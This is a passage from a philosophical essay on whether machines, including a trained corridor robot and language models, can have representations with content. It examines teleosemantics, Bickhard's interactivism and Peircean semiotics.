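In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact physical duplicate of him. Swampman goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to talk about philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But Swampman has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so on the usual versions of teleosemantics his brain states have no functions, and he has no beliefs about philosophy or anything else. Many people find this conclusion hard to accept.

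Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. Nothing can be water without being H₂O, though it was natural to think otherwise before anyone knew chemistry. Likewise, if having a certain history is part of what a belief is, a being could seem to have beliefs without having any. Papineau replies that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, so an imaginary duplicate is irrelevant to it. His critics argue that if beliefs could exist without any history of selection, such a history can't be what makes something a belief.

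Other accounts make functions depend less on the past. For Bence Nanay, roughly, a trait has a function if performing it would help the organism's fitness, so Swampman's eyes have functions immediately. Shea still requires a history but allows it to be short. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that, for Shea, Swampman has no settled contents at first but acquires them as he learns from his successes and failures. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, argues that Swampman's thoughts have meaning because we can best understand them as optimised to match the world, just as we can best explain a grandmaster's moves by a desire to win. This saves the intuition that his thoughts have meaning, but it makes content depend on what explains behaviour well, which is close to Dennett's view.

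Shea's reply seems the most plausible to me as a treatment of *learned* content, but it leaves the first moment unexplained.

Few machines, however, lack a history as Swampman does. When a company copies a trained network onto a thousand computers, each copy has its connections because of the training, so it shares the original's history. It is harder to say whether that history is of the right kind to give the network's states meaning.

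### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Developers train most neural networks by gradient descent. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight (the strength of a connection) would affect the network's error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose the robot uses a single weight, w, to predict the door from R. Its prediction is w × R, and an open door counts as 1 and a closed one as 0. If the error is half the square of the difference between the door and the prediction, each step changes w by

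step size × (door − w × R) × R.

The value of w changes only when R = 1. It moves toward 1 if the door is open and toward 0 if it is closed. With small steps, w ends up near 0.9, because the door is open on 45 of the 50 lit visits. If it were open on only half of them, w would end up near 0.5.

So the correlation between R and the door explains the weight. But no population of robots competed, and none left more copies of itself than the others. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still counts gradient descent as cumulative selection. It considers the objection that the changes aren't random, since the algorithm calculates their direction, and concludes that counting biased searches as cumulative selection does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) compares the random weights at the start of training, from which gradient descent strengthens the useful patterns,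 to variation in a population. But in this comparison, nothing regularly adds new variation the way mutation does in evolution.

These differences matter to biologists, but probably less for teleosemantics. The rat learned about the tone without a population of rats, and a theory that required reproduction would deny content to most of what people learn. Justin Garson argues that a process can give items functions just by retaining some and not others, as may happen with connections in a brain. Teleosemantics requires that a state have its present role because of what it correlated with, and gradient descent can meet that requirement.

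*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that selection can fix a state's content only if the system already uses the state in an organised way, and that teleosemantics therefore can't explain how representation begins. In a network with random weights, for example, the later layers don't yet make organised use of what the earlier ones produce. A defender of teleosemantics could reply that the states and their uses develop together during training, and that there is no exact moment at which content appears. This reply is plausible, but accepting it means conceding that selection isn't the whole explanation.

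The requirement that a state have a use also affects what researchers can conclude from comparing networks. According to the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of 2024, large networks trained on different data are becoming more alike in which inputs they treat as similar because they are all approaching a model of the same reality. Landau and Keren object that this convergence doesn't determine what any state is about. They recommend finding out which parts of a network use a state and what task this helps the network perform.

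### From symbol grounding to vector grounding

In 1990, Stevan Harnad introduced the symbol grounding problem, which is how the symbols in a computer could mean something by themselves and not just to the people who read them. He illustrated it with someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more characters. He proposed connecting the symbols to representations derived from the senses. Some of these preserve the shapes of things, and others pick out the features that distinguish one category from another.

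Language models don't store symbols of the kind Harnad had in mind. They turn each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and calculate with these. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that the same problem arises, since a model trained only on text seems to have exchanged a circle of symbols for a circle of numbers. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

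- Referential grounding connects a representation to something in the world.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations of perception and movement.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words.
- Communicative grounding is the work speakers do to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to a store of information.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations to more representations. The same objection applies to Harnad's solution. Imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears and does, and a network that learns from millions of such recordings to predict what comes next. Its word for "football" would be linked to images of the ball and to the movements of kicking it. But the network would only be predicting recordings, and we would still have to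 explain how the images came to be about footballs.

Coelho Mollo and Millière draw on theories like Dretske's and Millikan's to propose two conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world, and the system must have a history that gives the state the function of carrying that information. They think that text can satisfy the information condition indirectly, because people write it in response to the world. Similarly, most people have never been near enriched uranium and can think about it only because of what others have told them.

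The history is harder to supply. A language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text. But developers usually train chatbots further with human feedback. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness and helpfulness, a second network learns to predict the rankings, and the developers adjust the model so that the second network scores its answers highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model a *world-involving* function, one whose success depends on how things are outside language. If the model then says something false, it has failed at this function and so misrepresents.

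Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text may sometimes be enough. A model trained on lists of moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it helps to predict the next move. They think cameras and bodies aren't enough by themselves. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, wasn't rewarded for getting the world right. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the language model wasn't trained on the robot's successes and failures. In a post about the final version of their paper, which appeared in 2026, they say that newer robot models are better candidates because their training connects perception and action to success.

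### Truth or the raters' approval

The weak point in this argument is the role of human raters. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) contrasts a language model with a frog. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, whereas the model is judged on its language, and the connection to the world in its training comes from the raters. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics loses its force when extended from animals to such models.

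A system's states can still have content when people set its standard of success. A sniffer dog gets nothing from finding explosives except the reward its handler chooses to give, yet its states are about the smell of explosives. But the dog can smell explosives for itself, while a model trained only on text depends on people for both its information and its standard of success.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* makes the objection more precise by arguing that training on text gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and that further training redirects these states toward what people believe. If most raters share a false belief about history, they will reward answers that agree with it and mark down the true ones, so the training favours what the raters believe over what is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that raters' beliefs are often true, and that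 this is part of why the training works. But, as with the robot's light and doors, belief is the nearer cause of the reward and truth the more distant one, and it takes a further argument, like Millikan's or Neander's, to show that the state represents the more distant one.

The objection is weaker where success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. If a model gets a reward only when a program it has written runs correctly, a rater's false belief can't earn it the reward. The same is true of a robot trained to pick up a cup. So the case for world-involving functions may be good for some of a model's states and poor for others, depending on what its training rewarded.

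Some philosophers prefer not to rely on training history. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) argues for an alternative to functions that come from a system's past, and Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, applies theories of linguistic meaning, rather than theories of mental content, to language models' words. Coelho Mollo and Millière now allow that the best theory for artificial networks may differ from the one for animals. They also suggest that a model's states might have contents that don't match any human concept, because its training may reward it for tracking features of the world that people have never had a reason to name.

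## Meaning as an expectation the system can find to be wrong

On the teleosemantic account, R = 1 in the trained robot is wrong whenever a lamp is on behind a closed door. Someone who knows the robot's training history can work this out, but the robot can't. Mark Bickhard, a philosopher and psychologist at Lehigh University, objects that if only an onlooker could ever tell that a state was wrong, the state would represent something only for the onlooker.

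### The argument against encodingism

Three dots in Morse code stand for the letter S. The code is useful because a telegraph wire can carry dots but not letters, but anyone who uses it must already know the letter. Bickhard, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, thinks all codes are like this, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A code gets its content from another representation, which it stands in for.
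2. That representation may be a code too, but the chain has to end somewhere.
3. A code at the end of the chain would have nothing to stand in for. The most we could say about such a code, X, is that X represents whatever X represents, which gives it no content.
4. So if all representations were codes, none of them would have any content.

Bickhard calls the assumption that all representation is coding "encodingism" and concludes that it is incoherent. He accepts that Morse code and computer codes exist, but argues that something other than a code must ultimately supply their content.

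Bickhard (2009) also gives a historical version of the argument in *The interactivist model*. The universe contained no representations some thirteen billion years ago and contains some now, so he concludes that they must have arisen from things that weren't representations. Combining existing codes can't explain this. Fodor had argued that learning only recombines concepts a person already has, so the basic ones must be innate. Bickhard replies that if no process could produce a new basic representation, evolution couldn't have produced one either.

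Defenders of the correlational account will reject the first premise. They will say that activity in a frog's optic nerve depends on light by the laws of nature, and that nobody had to set up this dependence. The activity doesn't stand in for another representation the way three dots in Morse code stand in for a letter. Bickhard answers with the example of a neutrino detector in a mine. The number of neutrinos (particles that pass through most matter) it picks up depends on fusion in the sun. Nothing in the count itself shows that it is connected to anything, so physicists can use it as a code for what is happening in the sun only because they can already represent the count, the fusion and the connection between them.

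Likewise, if the robot had to know what R corresponded to, it would need some other way of representing light, so R wouldn't be its first representation of it. Training or selection may help an observer choose among the things that R corresponds to, but it doesn't give the robot access to any of them. Brette says in *What is computational neuroscience?* that the argument is very similar to his own criticism of the idea that neurons carry codes.

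The observer doesn't have to be conscious. A second machine could log R and the door's position, and anyone could find the ten mismatches in its log. But the log entries would have to represent the register and the door, and if they were codes, the regress would start again, as it would with a human observer if human thoughts were codes. Searle stops the regress by appealing to consciousness. Bickhard stops it with a different kind of representation, which he thinks even a single-celled organism can have in a very simple form.

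The argument works well against the view that a computer's symbols have meaning for the computer just because a programmer defined them. It is weaker against Dretske. The neutrino example shows that nobody can use a correspondence as evidence without knowing about it, but Dretske's account doesn't require an animal to know what its brain states correspond to. Bickhard still needs to explain why content must be accessible to the system that has it.

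### Why the system must be able to detect its errors

His reason is that animals learn from their mistakes. According to an old sceptical argument, nobody can check their own representations, because they would have to step outside themselves to compare them with the world. Bickhard thinks this is a good argument if representations are codes. Gładziejewski, in *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, explains how the problem leads to a regress. To find an error in one representation, a system would need a second representation of whether the first corresponds to the world, and a third to find an error in the second.

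But if no system could detect its own errors, none could learn from them or use them to correct its behaviour. *Information and Representation in Autonomous Agents* argues that the sceptical argument, if correct, would therefore destroy artificial intelligence and cognitive science too. Bickhard concludes that a theory of representation must allow for "system-detectable error", meaning that a system can, at least occasionally, find out that one of its own representations is wrong.

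Bickhard thinks teleosemantics fails this test because no frog has access to the evolutionary history that, on Millikan's account, determines what its brain states mean. He also uses her counterpart to Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a zoo lion. On her account the duplicate's organs have no functions, but it would behave just as the zoo lion does. Bickhard concludes that functions of this kind make no difference to what an animal does.

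Only an animal's present wiring can move its limbs, but a past correlation may explain why it has that wiring. Bickhard's argument that a correlation can't cause anything in an animal that has no access to it therefore seems too quick. Dretske's rat came to press the bar because its brain state correlated with the tone, and it didn't have to know about the correlation. It could also learn from the absence of food, whatever gives its brain state content. So animal learning doesn't refute theories on which content is inaccessible to the animal, although it gives us a reason to look for errors that a system can detect.

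### What the robot expects

In *Interactivism*, Bickhard starts from the problem of choosing what to do. A frog may have two flies and a worm within reach while a hawk's shadow passes over it. It needs to keep track internally of what it could do next, such as flicking its tongue to the left or jumping into the water. Bickhard calls the internal states that track these options indications of possible interactions, and his theory, interactivism, holds that they are the basic form of representation. An indication also specifies which internal states the interaction should lead to. If the frog acts and ends up in a different internal state, the indication was false, and the frog can respond to the failure.

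Bickhard therefore distinguishes contact from content. The frog's visual system is in contact with its surroundings because some situations put it in state A and others put it in state B. This sorts the situations into two types, but the frog does not represent what the situations in each type have in common. Content appears when state A produces an indication that flicking its tongue will work. In effect, the frog treats A-type situations as situations for tongue-flicking, and it can be wrong about that.

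R's dependence on light gives the corridor robot contact, but to give it content we have to add a few parts. Suppose it has a bumper that sets a second register to 1 when the robot hits something, and a counter that measures how far its wheels have turned. R = 1 now starts a one-metre drive and also stores the result that the drive should have, which is one metre on the counter and 0 on the bumper. When the drive ends, a circuit compares the actual result with the stored one. Over the 100 visits in the log, this is what happens:

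| Visits | Number | What the robot does | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, door open | 45 | Drives one metre | Match |
| Lit, door closed | 5 | Hits the door | Mismatch |
| Dark, door open | 5 | Stays put | None |
| Dark, door closed | 45 | Stays put | None |

The robot finds an error on 5 of its 50 drives by comparing the stored result with the actual result. Both results are inside the robot, so nobody has to compare R with the door, and the robot doesn't need a separate representation of the door. This is how Bickhard answers the sceptic.

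The robot never finds out that it could have left on five of the dark visits, because it had no expectation about driving that could fail. To find out, it would have to try driving in the dark now and then, and it would hit the door nine times out of ten.

The stored result matters because a bump can contradict it. A robot that had no stored result and simply backed away after every bump might behave the same way in the corridor, but a bump wouldn't contradict anything. We could tell the two designs apart by giving each robot a second task, such as pushing a box. The reflex would make the robot back away from the box too. A robot with stored results could expect a bump during this task and detect an error if it didn't touch the box.

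On the teleosemantic account, R got its content from the robot's training. For Bickhard, the content depends on what R = 1 leads the robot to expect now, so a robot built yesterday without any training could have it too.

### Building the machine

Bickhard's *Robots and Representations* describes in purely functional terms what the robot needs in order to "expect" something, which avoids assuming that it can already represent things. The robot needs a pointer, or stored address, to the routine that would carry out the interaction, and pointers to the internal states in which the interaction could end, such as a memory location that should then contain a 1. These pointers lead only to other parts of the machine, so they don't represent anything outside it. If they had to specify an external outcome, such as being outside the building, the machine would already need a way of representing that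 outcome.

The machine's outputs must also affect its later inputs through the environment. A program that receives a picture and prints a label doesn't meet this condition, however accurate its labels are.

Bickhard's *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content* adds a goal. While the goal is active, different sensory states select different strategies. The corridor robot might drive when R = 1 and wait ten minutes when R = 0. The goal can be a switch that keeps the strategies running until some internal condition holds, much as the bending metal strip in a thermostat keeps the furnace on until the room is warm. It doesn't have to represent the situation the robot is trying to reach.

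A simple machine of this kind may do very little with its errors. In a more useful design, a second system tries out changes to the machine only when interactions fail. Our robot might learn this way to check for a draught before it drives. If several interactions are possible, the machine can compare their expected results and choose the one that best serves its current priorities, as a frog might choose to escape from the hawk before eating the fly.

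Bickhard thinks such machines are easy to build in principle, but that interesting ones will be very complex. He also thinks they have to act at the right time. The standard mathematical theory of computation leaves out timing because it describes only the order of steps.

### From free movement to a door

Even in the modified robot, R = 1 seems to mean only that driving a metre will work. That content isn't about a door, since a crate just beyond an open door would make it false, and a large enough hole in a closed door would make it true. Bickhard accepts that simple creatures may represent no more than this. He says that flatworms don't represent what produces their inputs, and he isn't sure that frogs do.

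Bickhard takes his account of objects from the psychologist Jean Piaget. A child can look at a toy block, turn it over, chew it or drop it. Each of these interactions leads to the others, sometimes through further steps. Turning the block round, for example, brings its back into view. Together they form a web of possible interactions. The web survives putting the block in a toy box, because the child can get it out again, and it survives many other changes, but it doesn't survive burning the block. Bickhard proposes that a child represents the block by having a stable web of this kind.

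To represent the door, our robot would need many connected expectations. It would expect that driving through an open door leads to a place from which it can turn and drive back, and that pushing a closed door might open it and let the robot through. It would expect these possibilities to remain after it had gone away to recharge, but not after someone had bricked up the doorway. A single register can't provide all these expectations, although R could be part of a system that did.

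Bickhard extends the idea to numbers. Suppose a machine always tries a strategy three times before giving up. A second system that interacts with the machine the way the machine interacts with the world could come to represent "three" as a property of what the machine does.

The proposal explains well how a robot could treat a door as one lasting thing. But anything that offered the same interactions would fit the same web, whatever it was made of. Bickhard says that for an infant, a block is just its web of possible interactions, and that ideas about substances and molecules come later. That may be true of infants, but it leaves much about adult concepts unexplained.

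The distality problem also returns in a new form. Suppose the bumper jams at 0 and the robot presses against a closed door, its wheels slipping, until the counter reaches one metre. The actual result matches the stored one, so the robot detects no error. If R = 1 meant "free movement ahead", it was wrong. But in *Robots and Representations*, an indication attributes to the environment whatever properties are sufficient to produce the expected internal result. A closed door is sufficient when the wheels slip and the bumper is jammed, so on this reading R = 1 was right.

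A web of expectations would help, because the robot might next expect daylight on all sides and not find it. Bickhard also allows a second kind of error, in which an interaction ends as expected but doesn't satisfy the goal. These checks make the robot more likely to discover the problem, but each still ends in a comparison between internal states. The notes to Brain Inspired's *BI 109 Mark Bickhard* (2021) give a further standard, by which an anticipated interaction is true if carrying it out helps an organism maintain itself. That standard could make R = 1 wrong even when every comparison inside the robot gives a match, but it requires more than prediction.

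### Which predictors qualify?

Gładziejewski thinks theories like Bickhard's count too many things as representations. He agrees that representations guide action, but denies that this is what makes them representations. Cars allow people to travel long distances, but so do other things. He argues that a representation must also correspond to what it represents. Bickhard accepts that correspondences often explain why a system's expectations succeed, but denies that they are part of what makes a state a representation.

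Bickhard accepts that very simple systems can represent, because he thinks the first representations to evolve must have been simple. A controller that predicts its next sensor reading, acts, and then adjusts itself if the prediction fails seems to meet the conditions in *Robots and Representations*. So does the robot described earlier that goes round a ring of four rooms and can discover that its count no longer matches the light. Anyone who thinks these conditions are too weak has to say what else a representation needs.

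Bickhard doesn't think training a neural network gives it representations. In *Interactivism*, he describes the activity patterns in such networks as "trained transduction", meaning that a network learns to respond to certain inputs as a sensor is designed to. This criticism fits networks that only classify patterns, but a network that predicts the next word of a text does more, because its prediction can turn out to be wrong.

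But in ordinary training, a separate program compares the network's prediction with the next word of a stored text and adjusts the network's weights. The prediction has no effect on what the next word is, and the comparison usually stops after training. So the network itself doesn't detect the prediction error that developers measure, unless we count the training program as part of the system. If we do, the system resembles Bickhard's machine that changes itself after failures, but it still doesn't interact with an environment.

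Bickhard's argument about error supports the claim that representation requires expectations, but it doesn't show that these must concern the system's own actions. A robot bolted to the floor could expect the light to go off at six o'clock and find a minute later that it was still on, detecting an error without doing anything. Bickhard thinks that representation first arose to help agents choose what to do, which is plausible, but a passive predictor might still have representations with a different origin.

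When a network controls a robot, or a language model writes a program, runs it and receives the output, the system's actions do affect its later inputs, so a failure can change what it does next. But, as with the bumper, a system can respond to a failure without having expected success.

*What does it mean to represent?* (2022), which also treats representations as patterns that can turn out to be false, warns against calling every signal that correlates with an input a representation. It proposes experiments to test whether a brain can use a state apart from its present input, for instance in planning or imagination, and whether the state can produce error signals. In its example, someone curing meat has a unit that becomes active when salt is needed but missing, which can lead the person to fetch some. Similar tests on a network could check whether the same output from a program has different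 effects inside the network depending on the network's goal. A low prediction error during training wouldn't show whether it does.

Bickhard seems to have become stricter about machines. In *Robots and Representations*, he held that moderately complex robots naturally have representations of their own. Faggella (2015), in *Dr. Mark Bickhard*, quotes him as saying that computers could never have norms of success and failure, and that robots as currently conceived don't depend on keeping themselves going the way living things do, though future robots might. Bishop and Nasuto go further and deny that any assembly of mechanisms could make up a living, anticipatory system. If anticipation only means storing a result and comparing it with what happens, the robot with the bumper already anticipates. The remaining dispute is whether a mismatch between its registers is a mistake for the robot.

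## Signs and their interpretation in semiotics

Semiotics is the study of signs. One of its founders, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), held that a sign must be a sign *for* someone. *A Perfusion of Signs* quotes his definition of a sign as something that "stands to somebody for something in some respect or capacity".

On this view, the sign relation has three places. If smoke is the sign and fire is its object, the interpretant is the effect through which someone takes the smoke to stand for the fire, such as the thought that something is burning. Peirce compared the relation to giving. If Ann throws away a book and it happens to land in Ben's lap, she hasn't given it to him, although she got rid of it and he now has it. Similarly, fire causes smoke and smoke makes people cough, but these two facts together don't make the smoke a sign of fire. Someone who goes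 looking for the fire is treating the smoke as a sign, unlike someone who only coughs. We can ask whether the corridor robot's driving forward when R = 1 is more like the search or the cough.

### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce divided signs by what connects them to their objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce’s Theory of Signs*, an icon shares some quality with its object, as a portrait does. An index has a real connection with its object, as a weathercock does with the wind. A symbol depends on a convention or rule, as most words do. In the corridor example, a stored floor plan would be an icon, and the engineer's label "door open" is a symbol. R would be an index, if it is a sign at all. By 1903, Peirce suspected that pure icons and indices were hard or impossible to find, since most signs depend partly on convention.

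A molehill is an index of moles because moles make molehills. This causal connection exists even in fields that nobody visits, but for Peirce, a molehill signifies a mole only when something interprets it. The connection gives an interpreter a good reason to treat the molehill as a sign of a mole, but it relates only the molehill and the mole, while signification also requires an interpretation.

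In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the biological anthropologist Terrence Deacon describes what an interpreter adds. The smoke an animal smells today resembles smoke it has smelled before, and the earlier smoke came with fire, so the smell brings fire to mind. The animal must therefore recognise resemblances to use smoke as an index. The original corridor robot has no memory of earlier visits, so nothing like this happens when R goes to 1.

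Peirce also had a way to describe error. Suppose someone strikes a half-full petrol tank and tells from the sound that it isn't full. In Peirce's terms, the actual level of petrol is the dynamic object, and the object as the sign presents it, here "a tank that isn't full", is the immediate object. The immediate object can misrepresent the dynamic one. But the philosopher Joseph Ransdell, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes the immediate object to be the result of all earlier interpretations. If so, then on the five visits with a lamp, R = 1 can misrepresent the door only if something has already interpreted it as being about the door.

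### Is driving an interpretant?

An interpretant need not be a conscious thought. Peirce counted as interpretants both the feeling that music produces and the action of soldiers who lower their muskets at the command "Ground arms!" He once defined the interpretant as an effect "upon a person", but told his correspondent Lady Welby that those words were a "sop to Cerberus", because he despaired of making his broader conception understood. The encyclopedia article *Semiotics* accordingly allows the interpretant to occur in a "quasi mind".

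An interpretant can also be a habit. In Peirce's early account, every interpretant was another sign, which needed an interpretant of its own, and so on without end. He accepted this, but in his later work he allowed a chain of reasoning to end in a habit of acting. A habit can end the chain because it is a readiness to act that works without being interpreted.

So driving could be an interpretant, but one of Peirce's examples seems to count against the robot. He wrote that when a thermometer is connected to a heating and cooling apparatus so that it controls the temperature, people call this "automatic regulation" and don't say that a sign is at work. By this standard, McCarthy's thermostat would not be interpreting anything.

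Peirce took his test from biologists who wondered whether a tiny creature under the microscope was moving intelligently. They asked whether one event, A, produced a second, B, *as a means* to a third, C, that is, whether B happened when it was likely to lead to C and not otherwise. For the robot, A is R = 1, B is driving, and C is getting through the doorway.

Suppose that someone bricks up the doorway and hangs a lamp in the corridor that comes on as often as daylight used to. Driving now never leads through the doorway, and the different versions of the robot respond differently:

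| Robot | What it does when the corridor is lit |
|---|---|
| Wired by an engineer | Keeps hitting the bricks |
| Trained, with the link from R to the motor then fixed | Keeps hitting the bricks |
| Fitted with a bumper and a stored result | Detects a mismatch each time, but keeps hitting the bricks unless mismatches can change its wiring |
| Trained, and still keeping score | Hits the bricks 41 times, then stays put |

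The last robot's link from R = 1 to driving gained 40 points in training, so the 41st collision brings the total to −1. Only this robot comes close to passing Peirce's test, and it does so slowly. Once it stops driving, it will also never detect that someone has removed the bricks.

Semioticians distinguish an interpretant from a mere effect in several ways. An interpretant may be open to correction by a further response, it may be a habit that can change, or it may serve a purpose. The robot with the bumper begins to meet the first condition, since it can detect an error in Bickhard's sense, and the robot that keeps score meets the second. Requiring a habit that can change separates this account from teleosemantics. For Dretske, R keeps its function in a robot whose wiring was made permanent after training, but on Peirce's test its driving has become automatic regulation.

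Real machines met the requirement of a changeable habit around 1950. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) describes Elmer and Elsie, two electronic "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built around that time. They approached moderate light and avoided bright light, but when their batteries were low, the bright light of their hutch attracted them. The same light could therefore attract or repel a robot, depending on the robot's state.

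Another of Walter's robots moved toward light, and he repeatedly blew a whistle when the light was on. The robot began to approach the whistle too, but it stopped doing so if he kept blowing the whistle without the light. The whistle had perhaps become an index of light for the robot. At least, the robot's response depended on whether the whistle still accompanied light, not only on whether it once had.

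### How much of a sign process can a machine have?

Nöth (2008), in *Sign machines in the framework of Semiotics Unbounded*, discusses a book in which Susan Petrilli and Augusto Ponzio claim that intelligent machines have brought sign processes into the non-living world. Nöth thinks this is a matter of degree. Like Peirce, he rejects a sharp division between mind and matter and holds that the logical machines of the 1880s could reason in a limited way, although they produced no interpretants. Peirce called the process in which a sign produces an interpretant "semiosis", and Nöth calls what such machines do "quasi-semiosis".

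The main thing missing from quasi-semiosis is what Peirce called final causation. Unlike an ordinary cause, a purpose allows the same general result to come about by different means. Someone who wants to leave a building can try the door, look for a window or telephone for help, whereas the corridor robot can only drive.

Nöth finds some sign processes even in Searle's Chinese room. The person inside matches characters by their shapes, so he treats them as icons, and he uses indices when he arranges them in the order the rulebook requires. But these signs concern only things inside the room. To interpret the characters as Chinese speakers do, he would need what Peirce called collateral observation, or previous acquaintance with the things they stand for. A robot with a light sensor is only slightly better off than the man in this respect.

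Nöth thinks machines that learn, correct themselves or find their way by trial and error show "rudiments of semiosis". He contrasts them with deterministic machines, whose inputs completely fix their outputs. But unpredictability can't be what matters for semiosis. If we gave the corridor robot a random switch that sometimes stopped the motor, its input would no longer fix its output, but its driving would be no closer to an interpretation of R. Walter's robot is a better example because its response changed in a way that made sense given what had happened to it.

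Nöth was more generous in a 1997 article. He wrote that if a computer translates "Spot is a dog" into the logical formula Dog(Spot), the formula is an interpretant, because Peirce held that an interpretant is a new sign. This standard seems too easy to meet, because a program can make the translation by following the grammar of the sentence, whatever Spot is, so the new sign has no more connection with a dog than the old one had.

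### The tick's world and the robot's

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) studied signs in the lives of animals. He called the world as it appears to an organism its Umwelt. His best-known example is the tick, which hangs on a branch until a mammal passes. Butyric acid from the mammal's skin makes the tick let go, the touch of hair makes it run about, and warmth makes it bore into the skin and drink. The tick's Umwelt consists of these three stimuli, out of the hundreds that the mammal gives off.

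Each step is what von Uexküll called a functional cycle, in which something the animal perceives leads to an action that changes what it perceives next. His son Thure described the cycle in terms that resemble Peirce's. The tick is the interpreter, the acid is the sign, and the interpretant is a behavioral disposition that depends on the tick's biological condition. The object is harder to identify because the tick may have no representation of a mammal that connects the three steps.

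Von Uexküll admitted that the tick's responses were reflexes to physical and chemical stimuli. Each response on its own looks no more flexible than the robot's driving. He thought organisms differ from machines because an organism's parts belong to a living whole that acts by its own rules, whereas people supply a machine's rules.

Ziemke and Sharkey argue that learning robots blur this contrast. In an experiment by Phil Husbands and colleagues, simulated evolution produced controllers for a robot that had to approach a white triangle and avoid rectangles. The successful controllers often used only two pixels of the camera image. The experimenters chose the task but not which pixels would serve as signs of a triangle, and they would probably have designed something quite different.

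Two experiments on communication show why the use of a sign matters. Luc Steels and Paul Vogt had robots invent shared words for objects that they could both detect, but the robots used the words only to label things. Ziemke and Sharkey doubt that such labels are enough for meaning. In a simulation by Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, agents needed one another's signals to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, and after 1,000 generations the signals affected which mushrooms they approached. There is therefore a stronger case that the mushroom signals had what Peirce called interpretants than that the robots' words did.

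Even so, Ziemke and Sharkey conclude that the idea of meaning for the robot itself is highly questionable. A robot can follow the song of a male cricket just as a female cricket does, but nobody thinks the robot is trying to mate. The song matters to the cricket because it contributes to what von Uexküll called the animal's life-task. The robot has no such task, so only its designers or observers can judge whether it has succeeded. Ziemke and Sharkey add that nobody can put autonomy into a system that doesn't already contain it. This last claim is doubtful, because the first living things presumably came from matter that had no autonomy.

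Emmeche (2001) presents both sides in *Does a robot have an Umwelt?* If an Umwelt requires only a functional cycle, then robots have one, since their sensors guide their movements and their movements change what the sensors detect. But the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed would then have one too, which Emmeche finds hard to believe. For him, an Umwelt is an experienced world, whose signs include what Peirce called qualisigns, such as a feeling of red. An observer's ability to describe a machine as using signs doesn't show that the machine has any such feeling.

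Nobody can inspect another creature's Umwelt directly. Emmeche thinks we can reasonably infer that a bird has one, because its brain has the same evolutionary origin as ours. A robot's circuits don't, so its behaviour doesn't justify the same inference. This is a good reason not to credit robots with experience because of their behaviour, but it doesn't show that they lack it. It also leaves open whether a robot could have interpretants. Emmeche says that Peirce's notion of mind is broader than von Uexküll's notion of an Umwelt, and that Peirce would apparently have been willing to ascribe mind-like properties to robots.

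Others use the word Umwelt without settling this question. In *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics*, Soma and Herstad use it to describe how a robotic lawnmower behaves. *Kernel Based Cognitive Architecture for Autonomous Agents* (Serov, 2022) proposes an artificial agent that starts with a few reflexes and builds an inner world of its own symbols. Serov presents a design rather than an experiment, so it remains to be shown that such an agent would interpret anything.

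### Semiotics and language models

Recent work applies Peirce's terms to systems that generate text or images, but differs on who does the interpreting. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) treats the interpretant as a mental representation and the interpreter as the person who has it. *A Semiotics-Aware Framework for Evaluating Fidelity and Coverage in Natural Language Generation* (2026) ties the interpretant to a particular agent, whose concepts of smoke and fire come from a shared cultural background. This account fits a human reader well, but it doesn't establish that a model is such an agent.

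*The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) gives the model a larger role. A user writes a prompt, the model responds, and the user revises the prompt in light of the response, so meaning develops over the exchange. But the purpose is still the user's, since the prompt's immediate object is the user's intention and its dynamic object is whatever the user hopes to understand or change.

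Other definitions count the model as an interpreter from the start. *On Semiotic-Grounded Interpretive Evaluation of Generative Art* (2026) writes the interpretant as i = η(s), where s is the sign and η is the interpreter, either a human or a computational model. This helps compare how people and programs respond to pictures, but if any function from signs to responses counted as an interpreter, the corridor robot's wiring would too. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) instead describes the interpretant as the result of forming and using a representation again, in another subject or at a later stage, so one system could interpret its own earlier states. These definitions are choices about how to use the word "interpretant", and they don't show whether a language model takes a sentence to be about anything.

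By Peirce's test, a language model whose weights are fixed after training looks like the trained robot that keeps hitting the bricks. But if a program it has written fails and it tries another method, its response depends partly on whether the previous method worked. This response is closer to an interpretant than a translation into a formula is, although the user still set the goal.

### Does the third place rename the observer?

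If the "somebody" in Peirce's definition has to be a person, his theory adds little to the idea of derived intentionality. "Interpretant" would just be a new name for what happens in the mind of an engineer who reads R as "open door". The philosopher T. L. Short, whom Nöth discusses, similarly says that a natural sign such as smoke has no purpose of its own and is a sign because of its interpreter's purpose.

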